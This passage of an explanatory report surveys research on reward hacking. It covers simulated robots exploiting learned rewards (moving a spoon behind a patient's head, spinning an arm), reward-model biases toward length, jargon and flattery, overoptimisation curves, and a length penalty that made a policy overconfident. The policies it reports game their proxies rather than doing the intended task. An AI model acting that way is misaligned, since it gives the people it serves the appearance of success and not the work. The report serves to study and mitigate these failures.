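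Comparisons can also repair a proxy if they include the behaviour it gets wrong. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) used the same three simulators and a small gridworld. It kept the hand-written proxy and added a correction learned from simulated comparisons. Each comparison paired a recording of the policy trained on the current reward with one of a reference policy, such as an imitation of real governments' COVID measures. If the trained policy imposes heavy restrictions when few people are ill and the reference policy doesn't, the two recordings differ in political cost, and the correction can learn a weight for it.

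The repaired rewards produced policies that beat the reference policy in every environment. They also did at least as well as rewards learned entirely from comparisons, which needed more data and were less stable in three of the four environments. Small changes in a learned reward could greatly change how well the policy did.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also reversed the roles in the diabetes simulator, making the patient's health risk the true reward and the financial cost of insulin and hospital visits the proxy. Because this proxy left out health, the policy trained on it saved money with treatment that was dangerous to the patient. The earlier proxy had left out cost, which made treatment too expensive.

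### Robots trained on learned rewards

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, ran similar tests on rewards learned from comparisons. The three simulated tasks were a two-jointed arm reaching for a target, a robot feeding a patient with a spoon, and a robot scratching an itch on a patient's arm.

An expert policy trained on the true reward produced 324 recordings of each task. In some recordings, random actions replaced some or all of the expert's actions. The true reward determined which recording was better in each of the 52,326 possible pairs. Tien and colleagues fitted a neural network to these comparisons with the Bradley-Terry model and then trained a policy on the learned reward.

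| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new pairs | Success after training on the learned reward | Success after training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

A policy can also fail because its training went badly, which is easy to confuse with a flawed reward. *Q-Learning Lab* (2026) illustrates this with a gridworld in which the designer rewards falling into a pit. Jumping into the pit is the best policy when that reward is above 7.774 points. At 20 points, all ten trained agents learned to jump. At 5 points, agents also sought out the pit, but only because they had not trained long enough to find a better policy.

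Tien and colleagues checked for this by scoring both policies with the learned reward. In the feeding task, the learned reward gave 277 points to the policy trained on it and 124 to the policy trained on the true reward. The true reward gave them −27 and 129. The learned reward also scored the worse policy higher in the other two tasks, so training had successfully maximised a reward that was wrong. In another task, which used a running robot called HalfCheetah, the learned reward was roughly right when there were enough data, and the remaining failure came from training. The true reward in that task depends essentially on one attribute, forward speed.

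More comparisons helped in the feeding task, where success rose from 6% with 780 comparisons to 44% with 7,140 and 60% with 52,326. In the scratching task, success never got above about 1%. In the reaching task, the average true reward fell from −13 with the smallest dataset to −43 with the largest, even though accuracy on new pairs rose from 94% to 97%.

### What the learned rewards got wrong

The feeding robot's reward model used the signed distance between spoon and mouth instead of the absolute distance. Let d be this signed distance in centimetres, positive in front of the face and negative behind it. The true reward for position is then roughly −|d|, while the learned reward resembles −d. The two agree in front of the face, but ten centimetres behind the mouth, the true reward is −10 and the learned one is +10. The robot can therefore increase its learned reward by moving the spoon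 past the mouth and behind the patient's head.

In most recordings, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, and few showed it behind the head. The data therefore barely constrained the reward in that region, much as when a weight is undetermined, and the network extended the pattern it had learned elsewhere. The learned reward included distance to the mouth but misweighted it, with the wrong shape overall and the wrong sign behind the head.

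In the reaching task, the robot folded its arm and spun very fast. Joint speed doesn't affect the true reward, but it correlated slightly with success in the data, and the reward model gave it a small positive weight. This weight had little effect at the speeds in the recordings, but the policy increased speed far beyond them. A weight of 0.01, for example, adds 0.05 points at a speed of 5 and 5 points at a speed of 500. In the earlier flattery example, a fixed budget and diminishing returns kept the waste small. Neither limited speed within the range the robot could reach, so a small weight on a spurious feature dominated the reward.

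The scratching failure is harder to classify because scratching was effectively omitted from the reward model, even though the model received all the measurements needed to detect it. A scratch requires the tool to touch the itch, move a minimum distance from the previous point of contact and press no harder than a set limit. The model didn't learn to combine these measurements. It rewarded the movement of two arm joints instead, and the robot flailed near the itch. When Tien and colleagues added a single input that recorded whether a scratch had happened, performance improved greatly.

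Tien and colleagues then changed what the reward model could observe. Removing inputs that don't affect the true reward, such as joint angles and speeds, greatly improved the reaching policy. The more of these distractors they left in, the worse the policy got. In the feeding task, removing them didn't help, because the main error involved distance to the mouth, which the true reward depends on.

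They also hid information about the food from the feeding robot's reward model. In this comparison, the robot trained on the learned reward succeeded 97% of the time when the reward model had full information, but only 4% of the time when the food information was hidden. In the second case, the robot still brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time with the same information hidden, so the task was still possible.

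This is the clearest omission in their experiments, because a network can't weight a variable that isn't in its input. The omission also caused misweighting. To fit comparisons that depended on spilled food, the network put more weight on the distance to the mouth, one joint angle and two components of the robot's movement. Russell's argument concerns a proxy that is right about everything except the missing variable, but a learned reward that omits a variable may also have the wrong weights on the others.

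Tien and colleagues tried two remedies, and both failed. In one, they penalized the policy for leaving the range of the training data, using a second network to detect departures, but the policy learned to exploit that network too and did even worse. In the other, they collected new comparisons in 50 rounds, each using ten recordings of the latest policy, and performance stayed poor. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues got much better results from comparisons of this kind, but they started from a hand-written proxy and discouraged changes to it wherever it already agreed with the comparisons.

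### When two features always agree

Later work on robots and gridworlds has concentrated on spurious features that correlate with what people want. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026), a simulated robot has to pick up the larger of two cubes. In the training comparisons the larger cube is always red, so size and colour explain the choices equally well. At test time, the larger cube is blue.

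A reward model that received numerical measurements chose correctly in 98% of new comparisons with the original colours and in 54% after the colour swap. One that received camera images went from 83% to 17%, so it usually preferred the red cube. The comparisons followed the same rule in both cases, so the form of the input helped determine whether the model relied on size or colour, and images seem to have made colour the easier explanation. Increasing the number of comparisons from 200 to 2,000 improved standard methods only marginally, as expected if every new pair repeats the same correlation.

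Hwang and colleagues added a stated reason, "the cube is larger", and trained the model to explain each choice through that reason. Accuracy after the colour swap rose to 82% with numerical inputs and 71% with images. When only a quarter of the comparisons included reasons, accuracy with numerical inputs was still 78%. Reasons supply information that the choices lack, but the reasons in this experiment were always correct, and real people's might not be.

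When two features predict success equally well in the training data, chance can also determine which one the learned reward relies on. In *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) built six small gridworld tasks with misleading correlations. In some of them, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when it moves and becomes calm when it stops. In recordings where the agent goes straight to the goal and stops there, calm water predicts success, but the agent could calm the water by stopping anywhere.

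Chen and colleagues ran each experiment from five random starting points and found that the methods differed mainly in how often the learned reward depended on the misleading feature. On one task, which required crossing a row of lava, the standard method's average return was 8.7, with a standard deviation of 12.8. Their own method, which chooses informative recordings and ranks them in a single list, averaged 17.7, with a standard deviation of 2.0. An average over several runs can therefore hide the fact that some learned rewards are nearly correct and others badly wrong, even when all are fitted to the same kind of data.

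### Changing the type of error but not its size

An experiment to test whether omission is worse than misweighting would have to vary the type of error while holding its size fixed. No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done this for attributes in a simulated world. Karwowski and colleagues varied the size of the error, measured as an angle, without sorting errors by type. *Reward-Estimated Hypergradient for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Black-Box Follower* (2026) tests several types in one environment, including missing interactions between attributes, weights fixed at wrong values and superfluous features, but doesn't make the errors the same size.

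There is no obvious way to match omission and misweighting errors by size. In the recommender world, omitting two of the four attributes puts the proxy at 45° from the true reward, and so does overweighting a single attribute by a factor of 6.46. Both proxies lead to a true reward of 14.14, so the type of error makes no difference there. In the world where every attribute is indispensable, the same overweighting lowers the true reward by 0.39, which is like losing a third of the budget, but the loss from omission is infinite. A fair comparison would therefore need several environments and more than one measure of size.

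The closest experiments corrupt the reward for language models on mathematics problems, where answers can be checked. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, reversed a share of the rewards at random. With 20% reversed, the expected training update shrinks to 1 − 2 × 0.2 = 60% of its size but keeps its direction. The measured direction was intact even at 30%. Reversing the same share by a single rule, which rejected the longest correct responses and accepted the shortest incorrect ones, destroyed the direction. That rule in effect gives weight to brevity, which should have none. A wrong weight pushes the update the same way on every problem, so its errors don't cancel out as random errors do.

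The direction of an error matters too. In *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025), rewarding wrong answers did much more damage than failing to reward right ones, even when the total amount of error was the same.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) followed complete training runs on long decimal sums. Random errors in the reward only slowed learning. Rejecting correct answers written in a certain format also only slowed it, because the models learned to avoid that format. Accepting nearly correct answers made accuracy stop improving too early. In one comparison, performance collapsed when the reward accepted errors on only one side of the correct answer, but only leveled off when it accepted errors on both sides, even though this meant accepting strictly more errors.

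They also had the checker accept any response that contained a particular word. Once a model always uses the word, its reward no longer depends on correctness, so correctness is in effect an omitted attribute. When the word was "Certainly", the models put it at the start and still did mostly correct arithmetic, although they stopped improving below the level of normal training. When it was "python", they learned to write imitation computer code followed by an arbitrary number, and accuracy fell almost to zero. The checker ignored correctness in both cases, but the results differed because "Certainly" can precede a correct calculation, whereas the imitation code replaced the calculation. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume this kind of competition in their proof.

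## Measurements of what language reward models overweight and underweight

The true reward is unknown outside a simulation, but researchers can give a language reward model two versions of an answer that differ in one attribute and compare its scores with human preferences. This comparison requires no policy, so it measures the reward model's errors before any optimisation against the model.

### Five features of style

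*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested five features that language models tend to overuse: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). For each feature, GPT-4o answered 100 questions and then rewrote each answer to amplify the feature, for instance by replacing plain words with technical terms. To cancel out other changes that rewriting can cause, such as changes in grammar, GPT-4o then rewrote each amplified answer to remove the feature, and the study compared the two rewrites.

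Four reward models, all trained on Skywork, a public collection of about 80,000 comparisons, scored both versions. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. The vagueness questions needed expert knowledge of language technology, so three of the paper's authors judged those pairs.

The reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. Averaged over the five features, a feature's presence correlated at +0.36 with the models' choices and at −0.12 with people's. The models therefore err partly in the sign of the weight they give a feature, but the error differs between features.

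| Feature | Reward models chose the amplified answer | People chose it | Apparent error in the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% | Wrong sign |
| Vagueness | About 61% | Far less often | Wrong sign |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% | Penalty too small |
| Sycophancy | Slightly less often than people | About 50% | Small on average |
| List formatting | 89.5% | About as often | Small on average |

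Jargon is the closest case to omission. People clearly disliked it, while the models were almost evenly split, so a policy could add jargon with little or no loss of reward on average. These rates measure how often one version wins, not by how much, so they are better evidence of a weight's sign than of its size.

A weight can also be right on average but wrong in particular cases. The models chose the sycophantic answer nearly as often as people did, but disagreed with them in 40.6% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from a coin toss. For jargon, the models disagreed with people in more than half of pairs. A model that chose the jargon-heavy answer at random, at the rate in the table, would have disagreed in 49%, so the models' scores contained almost no information about which jargon-heavy answers people would accept.

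Some of the disagreement comes from the judges. The paper's agreement rates imply that all three judges chose the same answer in only about 16% of the length pairs and 22% of the sycophancy pairs, compared with 57% of the vagueness pairs. Even a perfect reward model would disagree with some two-to-one majorities, so 39.4% probably overstates the models' error. Random mistakes by judges are a less plausible explanation for the opposite correlations, because they pull a correlation towards zero without reversing it.

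Bharadwaj and colleagues also asked three general-purpose language models to pick the better answer directly. The models chose the sycophantic answer about 75% to 85% of the time. Developers who replace human labellers with such models may therefore get a reward that favours flattery more than people do.

### What the training data explain

To find the source of these weights, Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of the Skywork comparisons. When only one of the two answers was structured as a list, it was preferred 65.5% of the time. For jargon the figure was 54.4%. In the Bradley-Terry formula, these rates correspond to score differences of 0.64 and 0.18, so fitting tends to give both features a positive weight.

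However, the size of the imbalance doesn't predict the size of the error. List formatting had the largest imbalance but the least disagreement (12.6%), because people in the new test liked lists too. Jargon had a slight advantage in the training data, but people usually rejected it when nothing else changed. Jargon probably accompanies expertise in ordinary answers, so a model fitted to those answers can attribute some of the value of expertise to jargon.

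Length, vagueness and sycophancy had about the same correlation with human choices in the training data as in the new test, so a simple imbalance in the training data can't explain why the models reward length and vagueness. The models may have learned combinations of features that this analysis doesn't separate, or they may have had the preference before they were trained on the comparisons.

### Weights inherited from the base model

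In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) measured how much reward models retain from the language models they are built on. They studied ten leading reward models based on Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma families. They gave each one a prompt such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had it score every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as the answer. This finds the short answers each model scores highest and lowest, without relying on a sample.

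An earlier study found that a Gemma-based reward model gave its highest scores to variants of "Love" and a Llama-based one to variants of "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same comparisons. A follow-up study used 54 prompts and two lists of words compiled by psychologists, one for agency, the pursuit of individual goals (such as "success" and "skills"), and one for communion, or relationships with other people (such as "love" and "friends"). Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and ranked communion words lower. The pattern reversed when the prompt asked for the worst thing ever, as it should if the scores reflect values and not just familiar words. Before any reward training, the underlying language models already had the same split in the probabilities they assigned to these words.

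Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma, using identical comparisons and settings. The gap between the two was widest at the start, narrowed during the first third of training, and then stayed roughly constant. The data can't have caused the gap, because both models had the same data. The remaining gap therefore roughly measures how far the comparisons left these weights undetermined, although longer or less restricted training might have reduced it.

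More data reduced the difference between reward models built on Llama and Gemma, but it took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more to overcome it. Reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both after 100,000. Another developer's pair of reward models had a large gap even after more than 630,000 comparisons, possibly because the training method was designed to preserve more of the base model.

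These results show that weights differ, but not which weights are wrong. People disagree about freedom and love, and one-word answers are very unlike what reward models usually score. An inherited weight may even be better than the zero that a penalty on large weights would produce, because human-written text contains a lot of information about what people value.

Inheritance weakens two safeguards, though. If the policy comes from the same family as the reward model, it probably starts with the same leaning, and the KL penalty won't correct it. Fitting several reward models to the same data and looking for disagreement also works less well if they all share a base. Different base models would reveal leanings that different random starting values might not.

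### Repairs that supply a sign but not a size

Labelled pairs that isolate a feature can correct its weight. Bharadwaj and colleagues found training comparisons where neither answer had the feature, used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected answer, and kept the original preference. They then trained the reward models further on 500 to 1,000 such pairs per feature. The models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, with drops of 22.8 points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length. Accuracy on RewardBench, a standard set of test comparisons, hardly changed.

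Disagreement rose for two features, from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy and from 12.6% to 17.3% for list formatting. The 95% confidence intervals for both increases include zero, as does the interval for the improvement on length, so only the improvements on jargon and vagueness are clear. An increase is still plausible for sycophancy, because the models already chose the sycophantic answer slightly less often than people did, and the repair made them choose it even less often.

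The design of the new pairs makes such overcorrection likely. The added feature appears only in the losing answer, so lowering its weight always makes the recorded choices more probable. The pairs push the weight down without setting a point where it is low enough, so how far it falls depends on the number of pairs and the length of training. For list formatting, which people liked, the pairs also pushed the weight in the wrong direction.

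Developers of newer reward models seem to have similarly overcorrected for length. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. Each problem had a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length (171 words on average) and the same correct answer padded to 477 words. An older model did no better than chance when the lengths were similar, but usually chose the correct answer when it was padded. Several newer models, whose developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length, chose the correct answer less often when it was padded.

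All five models also penalised expressions of doubt. When a correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. The models scored confident wrong answers above hedged wrong ones, which is the opposite of what training an honest assistant requires. Fein and colleagues reduced the biases about length and doubt by removing the direction in a network's internal features that separates, for example, hedged answers from direct ones. This method did not reduce sycophancy.

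*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) starts from the attributes that should matter, whereas these repairs start from a list of features that shouldn't. A language model identifies the attributes that determine an answer's quality, such as factual accuracy and relevance, then rewrites the answer to be better or worse on one of them. The resulting pairs can distinguish between reward models that ordinary comparisons can't tell apart. For example, on a pair that differs only by one point of accuracy, the three reward models for the writing assistant in the first section would predict score differences of 3, 0 and 10.

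The method also pairs two answers with an unrelated question and labels them a tie. Since neither answer addresses the new question, any difference in score probably comes from something superficial, such as length or formatting. Training penalises that difference, so nobody has to list the superficial features in advance.

With a Gemma base model, the new method reached 87.8% accuracy on RewardBench, compared with 81.2% for standard training and 82.5% for an earlier method that also added artificial pairs. The largest gains were in safety and reasoning. On a second benchmark, which alters the test texts without changing their meaning, the new method did best on 21 of 23 kinds of alteration. In some versions of the experiment, it scored up to about 3 points lower than the earlier method on difficult chat comparisons.

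These pairs, too, show whether an attribute should raise or lower the reward, but not how to weigh it against other attributes. The more accurate answer is always labeled better, so a reward model can learn that accuracy should count, but it still has to learn from the original comparisons how much clarity to give up for it. The tie labels can also be wrong, because an insulting answer is worse than a polite one even if both are off topic. And if the language model never names an attribute, no pair isolates it.

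### Weights that a developer can read

Some reward models have explicit weights, like the traffic formula in the first section. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, collected ratings from 0 to 4 on five attributes for about 21,000 answers and trained a network to predict all five. Anyone who needs a single score has to decide how to combine them. The documentation for NVIDIA's *Llama3-70B-SteerLM-RM*, one of the resulting reward models, recommends

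0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence + 0.55 × complexity − 0.4 × verbosity

Here complexity means the expertise needed to write the answer. Suppose a rewrite replaces everyday language with specialist language, raising complexity by two points, and introduces errors that lower correctness by one point. If the other ratings stay the same, the score rises by 1.1 − 0.8 = 0.3, so the less accurate and less readable version scores higher. A developer can calculate this trade-off by hand and change it, whereas finding it in an ordinary reward model would take an experiment like the ones above.

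The weights came from a search for the values that did best on RewardBench. They reflect what separates better from worse answers on that test, which may differ from how much people value complexity. When Wang and colleagues trained language models, they used only the first three terms, a deliberate and easily seen omission that gave complexity and verbosity no direct weight.

Even when the weights are explicit, the data may not determine what they should be. Ratings of helpfulness and correctness had a correlation of 0.94, so shifting weight from one to the other would hardly change the ranking of these answers, but it could matter a great deal for an answer that seems helpful and is wrong. The ratings being weighted are also a network's predictions, with errors that nobody can read off the formula.

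Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, combine scores for 19 attributes and use a second, smaller network to set the weights for each prompt, so safety can count for a lot when a request is dangerous and for little when it is about algebra. Most of the 19 scores were strongly correlated with verbosity. To correct for this, they subtract from each score a multiple of the verbosity score, chosen to bring the correlation to zero on a reference dataset. If good answers in that dataset are longer because they contain more, the subtraction also removes credit they deserve.

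### What an audit can miss

An audit tests only the attributes that somebody chooses. Bharadwaj and colleagues picked five features that they already suspected reward models of overvaluing, so it isn't surprising that they found misweighting. To find an omission, an auditor has to think of an attribute that matters, vary it and notice that the score doesn't change. An auditor may well overlook the same attributes that the developers and labellers overlooked. These studies found few omissions, but that is only weak evidence that omissions are rare.

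Deleting part of a reward model's input can show how much its scores depend on that part. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to reward models that score solutions to mathematics problems. Removing the question changed the scores less than removing part of the solution. In one test, a reward model picked the highest-scoring of 16 solutions to each problem. The chosen solutions were correct 66.5% of the time when the model had the question and 66.1% when it didn't, compared with 64.4% without any selection.

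Changing the numbers in the question affected the reward model's scores much more than deleting the question did. The model therefore does respond to a mismatch between question and solution, even though the deletion result looks as if it omits whether a solution answers the question. Solutions also tend to repeat the important parts of a question, in which case deleting it removes little information.

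Newer methods search for biases without starting from a list of suspected ones. *RewardExplainer* (2026) generates possible explanations for a reward model's scores and filters them by editing the answers to test each one. From 50 pairs of answers, it identified six potential biases. *UNMASK* (2026) searches for features that predict which answer is preferred in a dataset, and rediscovered the effects of length, formatting and apologetic refusals. A search for what drives a reward model's scores can't find an omitted attribute, because that attribute has no effect on them. Comparing what predicts human choices with what predicts the scores could reveal some omissions, but only of attributes that vary in the data and that labellers notice.

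An audit also cannot confirm that a repair has worked. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) prove that, on any fixed set of test answers, a repair that removes a bias can look identical to one that shifts the bias to another feature or one that overcorrects. This holds even if the auditor knows the true reward of every test answer, because a policy trained on the repaired reward writes different answers from those in the test. In one of their training runs, a length penalty shortened the answers as intended but made the policy overconfident and less accurate. None of the 30 published papers they reviewed on such repairs reported the evidence needed to rule out the two bad outcomes. Getting that evidence requires optimising against the repaired reward, then checking the correctness and several features of the resulting answers.

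## Language models trained against learned rewards

An error in a reward model does harm only if a policy moves towards responses that exploit it. To measure the harm, researchers have to train policies and track the true reward during training, but asking people to judge every stage would be expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 pairs of responses. They fitted proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters to most of these labels, optimised GPT-3 language models against each proxy, and treated the gold model's score as the true reward.

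### A rise and then a fall

Gao and colleagues optimised in two ways. Best-of-n sampling generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward, while reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. With both methods, the true reward first rose and then fell, even as the proxy reward went on rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these curves fit the true reward R, measured from its starting value:

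best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α describes how much early optimisation helps, and β how strongly later optimisation reverses the gain. For best-of-n with invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the true reward peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, a KL divergence of 6.25. Best-of-n has a KL divergence of about log n − 1, so reaching the peak means choosing from about 1,400 responses. The whole gain disappears at d = 5, but getting there would mean choosing from about 200 billion responses. Reinforcement learning has no such practical limit. With it, the true reward peaks at about 14% of the KL divergence at which the gain disappears.

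Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data with n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results for n up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the decline was gentler. Training on more comparisons also helped, although with fewer than about 2,000 the reward models were hardly better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimisation but peaked at almost the same KL divergence. A KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early. It didn't improve the true reward at any given KL divergence from the starting model, though Gao and colleagues warn that this could depend on their training settings.

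Random error alone would not make the true reward fall. Suppose the proxy reward is the true reward plus independent noise, and the true reward and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance. Each additional point of proxy reward then brings half a point of true reward on average, however strong the optimisation. More noise makes the gain smaller but never negative. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the decline mainly to responses unlike those in the training data, where the relation between the two rewards weakens.

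They suggest two ways this could happen. Longer answers may always be better in the training data, so that the proxy rewards length without limit, which is a form of misweighting. Or the proxy may omit a relevant feature, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem. The curves show that learned rewards can fail under optimization pressure, as the argument from omission predicts, but misweighting would produce the same curves. Nobody knows which attributes the gold model responds to, so we can't tell which explanation is right from the curves alone.

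The experiment also doesn't measure any mismatch between the gold model's scores and what people really want, because the gold model supplied the labels. If the gold and proxy models both overrate long answers, for example, the measured true reward will rise with length too.

### What later work has revised

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the largest achievable gain is roughly proportional to

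√(the smaller of log M and K)

The argument treats the true rewards of different responses as independent draws from a normal distribution.

1. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the data contain no information about any others.
2. A policy can therefore do no better, on average, than the best of those 2M responses.
3. The best of N normal draws is on average at most √(2 log N) standard deviations above the mean.
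4. A separate argument shows that a policy with a KL divergence of K can gain at most √(2K) standard deviations, however much data there is.

In the simplest version, where every response is relevant to every prompt, 600 comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.8 standard deviations and 300,000 allow 5.2. Five hundred times as much data raises the maximum gain by little more than a third. Allowing a KL divergence much beyond log M doesn't increase the achievable gain and leaves more room for overoptimisation.

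Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For each proxy, they recorded the highest true reward that best-of-n reached. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 57.1% for M itself. Log M explained almost as much, at 99.0%, and slightly more when the labels were noisy, so the results for this proxy support slow growth more firmly than the exact formula. For the two larger proxies, √(log M) fit better than log M when the labels had no noise.

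This result concerns the height of the peak, not the fall after it. The model also has no attributes, since the reward of one response can't be used to predict the reward of another. Real reward models generalise between responses through attributes such as length, which is how a single wrong weight can affect millions of responses.

Some newer methods skip the reward model and fit the policy directly to the comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in quality with these methods, as judged by GPT-4. The curve used for reinforcement learning fitted these results with half the error of a quadratic. Correcting for length during training did not prevent overoptimisation and may have made it worse. Smaller models, and models held closer to their starting point, relied more on simple features such as length.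 So a separate reward model is not the only source of wrong weights.

Refitting the reward model to fresh comparisons should help. If a developer covers the distance d in k equal stages and refits before each one, the formula of Gao and colleagues predicts an additional true reward of β × d × log k, assuming that α and β stay constant across stages and that the distances add up. The benefit comes entirely from the β term, so refitting reduces the later decline but not the noise that makes true reward rise more slowly than the proxy reward early on.

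### Reward models that agree until training begins

If the comparisons leave some weights undetermined, reward models fitted to the same data should agree on ordinary responses and disagree on unusual ones. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues tested this with 25 reward models for each task and model size. They trained five base models from scratch, differing only in random seed, then fitted each one to the same labelled data five times.

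The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on new data of the same kind as their training data. On conversations with an assistant, the largest ones averaged 69.2% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. But when two models built on different bases each picked the best of 16 responses, they disagreed more than half the time. Each model also scored the responses it picked much higher than the others did. Reinforcement learning made the models agree even less about which responses were better, especially when the KL penalty was weak. Models that shared a base agreed more, which is further evidence that reward models inherit some of their weights from the base.

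Averaging several reward models should reduce some of the error. In the summarisation task, a larger reward model rated the chosen summary higher than the starting model's summary 85.3% of the time when a single reward model had picked it, 87.3% when an average of five models with the same base had, and 90% when the five had different bases. In reinforcement learning, the true reward, as the larger model measured it, fell most often with single reward models and least often with averages of models with different bases.

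These figures probably overstate how well all the methods work, because the larger reward model was trained on the same comparisons. Eisenstein and colleagues found more overoptimisation when they used a general-purpose language model as the judge instead.

Averaging also did not correct some errors. The table shows five changes that occurred during reinforcement learning even when the reward was an average across five models built on different bases. The last column uses this report's terms and is not part of the study.

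| Task | What changed in the policy's responses | What the training data suggested | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | About half of answers became lists | About 8% of both preferred and rejected answers were lists | Too much weight on lists |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | Length doubled | Preferred summaries were slightly longer | Wrong shape |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | Copying from the post doubled | Slight preference for copying | Wrong shape |
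| Summaries rewarded for factual consistency | Summaries became much shorter | Labels covered only consistency | Omission of informativeness |
| Summaries rewarded for factual consistency | Fewer contained numbers | Labels covered only consistency | Omission of informativeness |

The last two rows clearly illustrate Russell's argument in a learned reward. The reward model judged only whether a summary was consistent with its source. A summary that gives no figures can't get a figure wrong, so training for consistency made the summaries less informative. Wang and colleagues describe the general problem as a proxy that gives the same score to very different behaviours, which pushes the policy towards whichever is easiest to produce. The omission here came from the choice of what to label, so more labels of the same kind would not have fixed it.

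In the Reddit task, by contrast, the reward models had learned a real but slight length preference and extended it far beyond the range in the data. Misweighting and omission both caused large changes that people hadn't asked for, and all five models in the average agreed on them.

The arithmetic of averaging explains this pattern. Suppose each model's score is the true reward plus an error that all the models share and an error of its own. Averaging five models cuts the typical size of their separate errors by a factor of 2.2, the square root of five, but leaves the shared error unchanged. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that as the number of models grows, the trained policy approaches the one that would be best for their average reward. If that average is biased, the policy will be too. Averaging therefore helps with weights that depend on random starting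 values, but not with attributes that every model omits or misweights in the same way.

### When a KL penalty allows extreme errors

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that a KL penalty may also fail to contain errors if they are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of a very large error shrinks more slowly than exponentially. Suppose that one in a million of the starting model's responses has an error of at least 1,000 points. A policy that produces such responses one time in a thousand, and otherwise copies the starting model, gains at least about a point of average proxy reward for a KL divergence of only 0.006. With rarer and larger errors, the same gain requires even less divergence, so the proxy reward can grow without limit while the true reward stays where it started. If the errors are instead light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and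 the true reward is itself light-tailed with no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises the true reward without limit. The two reward models tested in the paper looked mostly light-tailed. For one of them, the best response found by a deliberate search would have required 13 units of KL divergence for a gain of about 0.02 points. But real errors are probably not independent of the true reward, since a weight on length, for instance, affects good and bad answers in systematic ways. The light-tailed result therefore doesn't guarantee that current training is safe.

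### A length penalty that cost accuracy

The length penalty that made a policy overconfident and less accurate was an attempt to cancel a wrong weight. Lamparth and colleagues started from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, and scored its responses with a reward model that ranks among the best publicly available ones. From each score they subtracted

λ × (number of tokens) / 100

where a token is a word or part of a word. They trained for 600 steps with λ at 0, 4 and 8, using four random seeds for each value and a KL penalty throughout.

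| Measure | No penalty (λ = 0) | Strongest penalty (λ = 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average confidence expressed | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA (open questions) | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Accuracy on MMLU (multiple choice) | Unchanged | Unchanged |

The third row gives the probability that the model expresses more confidence in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance. The policy became more confident overall, while its confidence became less informative about whether it was right. It also lost more than a quarter of its correct answers on TriviaQA. Training without the penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy at the starting model's level, so the penalty caused the changes. A test of sycophancy showed no significant change.

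Reward bias substitution, as Lamparth and colleagues call it, occurs when a repair removes one bias and optimisation then exploits another that is correlated with it. When the repair is a length penalty, confidence is a plausible candidate for the second bias. Reward models already tend to penalise qualifications, and a length penalty further rewards dropping them because they make an answer longer.

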